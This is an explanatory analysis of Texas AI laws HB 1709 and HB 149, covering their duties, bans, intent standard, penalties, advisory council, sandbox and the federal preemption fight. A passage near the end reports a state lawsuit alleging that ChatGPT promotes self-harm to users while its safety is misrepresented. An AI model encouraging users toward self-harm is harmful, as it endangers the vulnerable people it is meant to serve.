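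For systems that met the test, HB 1709 required developers, deployers and distributors (companies that bring someone else's system to market) to use reasonable care. A developer had to give each deployer a "High-Risk Report" on the system's proper uses, known limits, performance, training data and risks of discrimination. A deployer had to write an impact assessment each year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, and the monitoring after launch. The attorney general could demand to see it. A company that knew its system broke the rules had to fix, suspend or withdraw it. A company that had carried out its duties was presumed to have used reasonable care.

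The bill required that consumers be told before or during their dealings with a high-risk system that they were interacting with AI, even if this was obvious. The notice had to name the factors in the decision and describe what humans and machines each contributed to it. A consumer could demand an explanation, and could appeal a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bill set no procedure for the appeal and did not specify who would hear it.

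Hiring was on the list of consequential decisions, but Capriglione may have accidentally weakened protection for job applicants when he changed the definition of the "consumers" HB 1709 protected. The 2024 draft had covered every Texas resident, but HB 1709 excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". A company could have argued that a job applicant was no longer a consumer.

The bans in HB 1709 still covered social scoring, harmful manipulation, identifying people with images gathered from the internet, and inferring traits such as race or political opinions from biometric data. In the last two bans, Capriglione had replaced the draft's test of what a system can do with a test of its purpose. He kept the capability test for child sexual abuse material and unlawful sexual deepfakes, so the bill would have banned any system capable of producing them. Read literally, that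 ban would have covered many general-purpose image generators.

The bill exempted small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, from the whole chapter. They were exempt even from the bans, although Capriglione had written in May that the risks the bans addressed were unacceptable in any AI system. The bill also exempted spreadsheets, spam filters and similar tools unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Most open-source developers would have had to take reasonable steps to keep others from using their systems for high-risk purposes. The bill would also have overridden city rules on high-risk AI.

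The attorney general would enforce the law after giving a company 30 days to fix a violation. DIR would run the sandbox, where participants could run tests for up to 36 months and would have to report quarterly. The Texas AI Council would have eight voting members from the public and two nonvoting legislators. In December Capriglione added two tasks for the council, investigating "regulatory capture" by technology companies and investigating tools for censoring users or competitors. The censorship task probably reflects conservative complaints about social media, since nothing like it appears in the May framework or the 2024 draft.

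### The objections

More than 20 policy groups warned Texas lawmakers in a letter that the 2024 draft would burden companies with compliance costs and drive away open-source projects. Americans for Tax Reform, whose president, Grover Norquist, signed the letter, said Utah's lighter AI law was a better model for a conservative state.

Ball worked out the costs in the most detail. He named seven uses of AI in hiring a single employee, from writing the job description to setting the salary, and argued that each would need its own impact assessment. He estimated that a company that wrote none could face fines of $350,000 to $1.4 million. The upper figure looks wrong because it assumes the maximum fine of $200,000 per violation, which HB 1709 reserved for banned uses and violations that a company cannot cure. Fines for seven missing assessments would total at most $700,000, and would apply only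 if the company failed to supply the assessments within 30 days of notice.

A job description drafted by a chatbot also probably does not outweigh everything else in a hiring decision. Still, a large company would have had to check many ordinary tools to find out which ones the law covered, and Ball was right that this would be expensive.

His point about intent is stronger. HB 1709 dropped the draft's explicit mention of discriminatory "impact", but he noted that existing precedent still allows claims of disparate impact. He thought the bill depended on such claims, because making companies document the risk of discrimination is of little use if only deliberate discrimination is illegal.

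Other critics thought the law was unnecessary. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the 2024 draft "a good start" in *Texas Lawmakers Should Consider Balanced AI Rules to Protect Texans and Innovation*, but argued that existing discrimination laws apply to people who use AI. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, told Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, that HB 1709 would add a third layer on top of state and federal discrimination law. She said that if the country needed such rules, they should be federal.

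Opponents also accused Capriglione of copying Europe, as in Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025). Scherer, who had testified to the committee in April, replied that HB 1709 was "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the EU law. He seems right overall, though Meyer found that one duty went further, because developers had to keep detailed records of training data, while the EU asks for a summary. The bill seems to resemble the EU law mainly in its bans, since its duties look like those in Colorado's law.

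Scherer complained that HB 1709 had become too easy to avoid. A company could assign a person to rubber-stamp the software's recommendations and then claim that AI was not the substantial factor. The state could answer that this person's approval added nothing to the decision, but it would have to prove what went on inside the company. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* records similar worries about broad exemptions in the Texas, Connecticut and multistate proposals. The federation and EPIC, a privacy organization, wanted individuals to have the right to sue, which Capriglione had just removed.

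"It's hard to come up with a bill that everybody likes," Capriglione said on a panel that The Dallas Express covered, adding that he wanted a model for other Republican states. He presented the draft as friendlier to business than Colorado's law, according to MultiState's *Texas Proposal Targets AI Developers, Deployers, and Distributors*. In February 2025 he told Pluribus News that algorithmic bias and censorship gave Texans "valid reasons" to demand accountability.

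The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, responded to the patchwork objection in its *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics*. It argued that neither party in Congress had shown it could act and that states were writing their bills to match one another. But that defense relied on Texas staying close to the multistate model, which was what many conservatives disliked about HB 1709. On March 14, 2025, Capriglione replaced the bill with HB 149.

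## The law Texas passed: HB 149, its council and sandbox, and the federal challenge

HB 149 has the same name as HB 1709 and some of the same bans, but Capriglione dropped the duties that had made the earlier bill controversial. A private company that uses AI to hire, lend or rent out apartments does not have to assess the system for bias or, outside health care, tell anyone it is using AI. The law mostly punishes building or using AI for a short list of harmful purposes.

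### Passage

Capriglione filed HB 149 on March 14, 2025. It went the same day to the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which he chaired. The committee heard testimony on March 26 and approved a substitute on April 2. The bill eventually had twelve sponsors, eight Republicans and four Democrats, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025).

The House approved the bill 147 to 0 on April 22 and by the same count in the final vote on April 23. Some members then put corrections in the House journal. With those corrections, the first vote was 137 to 10 and the final vote was 146 to 3.

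Republican Sen. Charles Schwertner carried the bill in the Senate, where it went to the Committee on Business and Commerce. In December the committee had recommended public bias audits of private companies' algorithms, but in May, according to LegiScan, it approved a version of HB 149 that did not require them. The full Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 on May 23 after adopting three amendments by Schwertner. The House accepted the Senate's changes 121 to 17 on May 30, and Gov. Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22, the last day he could have vetoed it.

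The final text differs from the Senate committee's version in at least three places, which are probably Schwertner's three amendments. A federally insured bank that follows banking law now counts as complying with the ban on discrimination. A new sentence says that the section on constitutional rights does not create or expand any right. The provision on chatbots that imitate a child in sexual conversations now covers systems that engage in such conversations. The committee's version covered any system "capable of" them, which could have included most general-purpose chatbots.

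The statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites testimony to the select committee and the Delivery of Government Efficiency committee about AI systems that "may inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make harmful mistakes. This is an odd justification for HB 149, because the law does not cover inadvertent bias.

### What Capriglione cut

| Provision | HB 1709 | HB 149 |
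| --- | --- | --- |
| Private companies' use of high-risk AI | Reasonable care, reports, yearly impact assessments | No such duties |
| Discrimination | Duty to guard against it | Ban on intentional, already unlawful discrimination |
| Social scoring | Banned | Banned for government only |
| Notice that a person is dealing with AI | For high-risk systems | For government systems and in health care |
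| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |
| City rules | Overridden on high-risk AI | Overridden on any use of AI |
| Cure period | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fine for a violation the company could have cured | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Top fine for a single violation | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Texas AI Council | Could write rules | Cannot write rules |

The cuts closely follow the objections to HB 1709. Dean Ball had complained about the cost of impact assessments, which HB 149 does not require. NetChoice and others had argued that existing discrimination law was enough, and HB 149 bans only discrimination that another law already prohibits. Insurers are exempt from the discrimination section if they are subject to the state's insurance rules on unfair practices, which is close to what their association had asked the select committee for in October 2024. The exemption also covers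 the developers of insurers' AI systems, although the association had wanted vendors held responsible for their own violations.

Pressure from industry and conservative groups explains the cuts better than events in Washington do. Republicans in Congress proposed their ban on state AI laws in May 2025, two months after Capriglione filed HB 149 and weeks after the Texas House had passed it. The general mood may have mattered, since President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety that January.

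### The bans and the intent standard

The definition of AI is broad and covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Capriglione's act also reaches any company that does business in Texas or whose product Texans use. However, the bans themselves are narrow. No person or company may:

- develop or deploy AI in a way that intentionally aims to get someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime;
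- develop or deploy AI with the sole intent of impairing someone's rights under the U.S. Constitution;
- develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, which includes groups defined by race, sex, age, religion or disability;
- develop or distribute AI with the sole intent of producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes;
- intentionally develop or distribute a chatbot that engages in sexual conversations while imitating a child.

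Two more bans apply only to state and local government. The first prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or violates someone's rights. The second prohibits using biometric data, or images gathered from the internet, to identify a specific person without consent, but only if gathering the material would infringe a legal right.

The words "sole intent" may be the law's weakest point. HB 1709 would have banned any system able to produce sexual deepfakes. Under HB 149, the developer of an app that "undresses" people in photographs could argue that the app was also intended for fashion design. A court might not believe this, but the state would have to prove that the developer had no other purpose. Lucas Hansen had told the select committee that malice would be hard to prove, and sole intent is harder to prove than malice.

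The discrimination section requires an intent to discriminate, but that need not be the sole intent. It adds that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. The state could therefore use statistics alongside emails or design documents, but could not prove intent with statistics alone.

HB 149 also tightens one part of the state's biometric privacy law and loosens another. A company can no longer treat an online photograph of someone as consent to capture their face geometry, unless that person posted it. But companies may now train AI on biometric data without following the privacy law, as long as nobody uses the system to identify a specific individual.

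### Government notices

An agency that offers the public an AI system must tell people they are dealing with AI, even when it is obvious. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, and agencies can provide it through a link to another page. DIR has published a standard template called AI System Facts. Agencies don't have to send completed notices to DIR for review, according to Industry Insider.

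Health care providers must give patients a similar notice no later than the day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. This requirement seems to cover private doctors as well as public hospitals, but that is uncertain because the provision refers back to a duty that applies to government agencies.

### Enforcement and defenses

Only the attorney general can enforce the bans and notice duties, and individuals cannot sue. After receiving a complaint through the office's website, the attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, known limitations and monitoring.

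If the attorney general decides that a company has broken the law, the company gets a written notice and 60 days to fix the problem. It must also submit a statement with evidence of the fix and of any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat. If it does all this in time, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise the court decides whether the violation was curable, and the penalties are:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, or for breaking the promises in the written statement;
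- $80,000 to $200,000 for each uncurable violation;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

A state agency can also suspend or revoke a violator's professional license or fine the violator up to $100,000, but only after a violation is found in the attorney general's case and the attorney general recommends the sanction.

Companies have several defenses. A developer is not liable if someone else misuses its system. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through outside feedback or its own testing, including "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave. It is also not liable for a violation found in an internal review if it substantially follows NIST's guide to generative AI risks or another recognized framework. The discovery defense gives companies an incentive to test, but read literally, it also protects a company that finds a violation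 and does nothing about it. The attorney general also cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

The law presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. The phrase looks like a leftover from HB 1709.

### An example: screening résumés

Suppose an employer uses software to score résumés and gives the score more weight than any other factor in choosing whom to interview. The tool rejects 60 percent of applicants over 50 and 40 percent of younger ones. Nobody wanted this disparity, but the developer had trained the tool on the résumés of past hires, most of whom were young.

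HB 1709 would have treated this as a high-risk system. The developer would have had to describe the risk of discrimination to the employer, and the employer would have had to assess it every year and take reasonable care to prevent it. An employer that did neither and ignored the state's 30-day notice would have faced fines of $50,000 to $100,000 per violation. If a court counted the missing assessment and the lack of care as two violations, the total would have been $100,000 to $200,000. An employer that met all its duties would have had a good defense even if the gap remained.

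Under HB 149, the employer is not liable. The gap of 20 percentage points is a disparate impact, which does not by itself violate the law, and the law did not require the employer to measure it.

HB 149's penalties can be severe, but only for an employer that discriminates on purpose, leaves evidence and ignores a warning. If a manager had emailed the developer to ask for a tool that favored people under 50, the email would be evidence of intent, and the employer would probably have broken the law. It would still have 60 days to replace the tool and document the change, and would pay nothing if it did. Otherwise, the fine would be $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one. The law does not specify which category past rejections belong in. If the employer kept using the tool for 30 days after the deadline, the daily penalty of $2,000 to $40,000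 would total $60,000 to $1.2 million.

The employer is also unlikely to get caught. It doesn't have to tell applicants that software screened them, so few would know to complain. The complaint system is for a "consumer", a term that excludes people acting "in a commercial or employment context", so an applicant may not be entitled to file the complaint that starts an investigation, even though the ban protects applicants from age discrimination. A rejected applicant could still sue under federal age discrimination law, although courts disagree about whether applicants can rely on disparate impact under that law.

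### The Texas AI Council and the sandbox

The Texas AI Council has seven seats for members of the public with relevant expertise. The governor appoints three and picks the chair, and the lieutenant governor and the Speaker appoint two each. Members serve staggered four-year terms.

The council's job is to study and advise. It can report to the Legislature on ethics, privacy and legal risks, identify laws that hinder innovation, and train state and local employees. It also has the two tasks Capriglione had added to HB 1709, one on regulatory capture and one on censorship. It cannot issue rules or binding guidance, or override a state agency.

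DIR runs the regulatory sandbox in consultation with the council. The program lets a company test an AI system without a license or registration that Texas would normally require. To enter, a company needs approval from DIR and from any agency that regulates its field. It must describe the system and assess its benefits and its potential effects on consumers, privacy and public safety. It must also plan for what could go wrong and prove that it complies with federal AI law.

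A test can last 36 months, or longer if DIR finds good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish the company for breaking a rule that the program has waived. HB 149's own bans and notice requirements still apply. The company reports every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback, and DIR reports to the Legislature every year. If a test becomes dangerous or breaks the law, the council or the relevant agency can recommend that DIR remove the company.

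### The first year in force

By the summer of 2026, the council apparently still had no members. DIR's director, Tony Sauerhoff, told his board that appointments were pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. Abbott had already named eight people to a separate advisory board on government AI in November 2025, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025). One was Anh Selissen of the transportation department, who had testified at the select committee's October hearing.

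The six agencies in the headline are using a government sandbox created by SB 1964, which is separate from HB 149's sandbox for the private sector. No company appears to have entered the HB 149 program yet. This may be partly because DIR is supposed to consult the council in setting up the program, and there is no council. HB 149 also excuses agencies from any duty for which the Legislature has not appropriated money.

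Enforcement also started slowly. The attorney general had until September 1, 2026, eight months after the law took effect, to put the complaint form online. No public enforcement action under HB 149 appears to have occurred since then.

On October 23, 2026, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging among other things that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". Although HB 149 covers self-harm, Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists only two counts, one under the state's deceptive practices law and one under a law on children's online safety. The choice makes sense because HB 149 would have required Paxton to show that OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm, and to give the company 60 days to fix the problem before suing.

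### The challenge from Washington

When Abbott signed Capriglione's bill, the federal budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and states that ignored it risked losing a large amount of federal money. In a message attached to the Texas bill, Abbott explained that he was signing because nobody yet knew what Congress would decide, and that he would have state agencies protect the federal money if Congress banned enforcement. The message was of limited practical use because Texas voters elect the attorney general separately and the governor cannot tell that office which cases to bring.

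Texas Republicans were on both sides of the dispute. Sen. Ted Cruz was the moratorium's leading advocate in the U.S. Senate, while Republicans in Austin had just passed a law that the moratorium could have frozen. On July 1, 2025, nine days after Abbott signed HB 149, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority after a compromise failed.

Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress by signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so HB 149 took effect three weeks later as planned. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. HB 1709 would have looked much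 like that law to the task force, so Capriglione probably made the bill safer from a federal challenge by narrowing it, whether or not he intended to.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws. Later that spring, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most of HB 149's bans cover both developing and deploying AI, so such a rule might block Texas from suing a developer but still let it sue the employer or app company that used the system. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws.

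### New officeholders

Most of the people who passed HB 149 will not carry it out. Capriglione did not run for another term. *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* (Downey, 2026) reported that in November 2026, Democrats won the Texas House for the first time in more than two decades and voters removed Abbott and Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick.

Nathan Johnson will become Texas's first Democratic attorney general in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*). He was a state senator in 2025, so he was one of the 31 who voted for HB 149. He and the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, have promised more industry regulation and consumer protection (Law360, *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*).

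Johnson could investigate complaints more aggressively than Paxton did, but he cannot remove the intent standard or shorten the cure period. Only the Legislature can do that, in the session that begins on January 12, 2027. For cases of unintended harm, Johnson will probably find the deceptive practices law more useful, as Paxton did.

The new leaders could have more influence over the council. Hinojosa and the incoming lieutenant governor, Vikki Goodwin, take office in January. *Texas' new Democratic leaders tap GOP to steer transitions* (Guo and Serrano, 2026) reported that Senfronia Thompson is preparing to become Speaker, though the House still has to elect her. If the outgoing Republicans leave the seats empty, these three Democrats will choose all seven members. They would then control the council, which Capriglione had assigned to look for censorship by technology companies, and could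 have it look for bias in hiring or housing instead, though it could still only advise.
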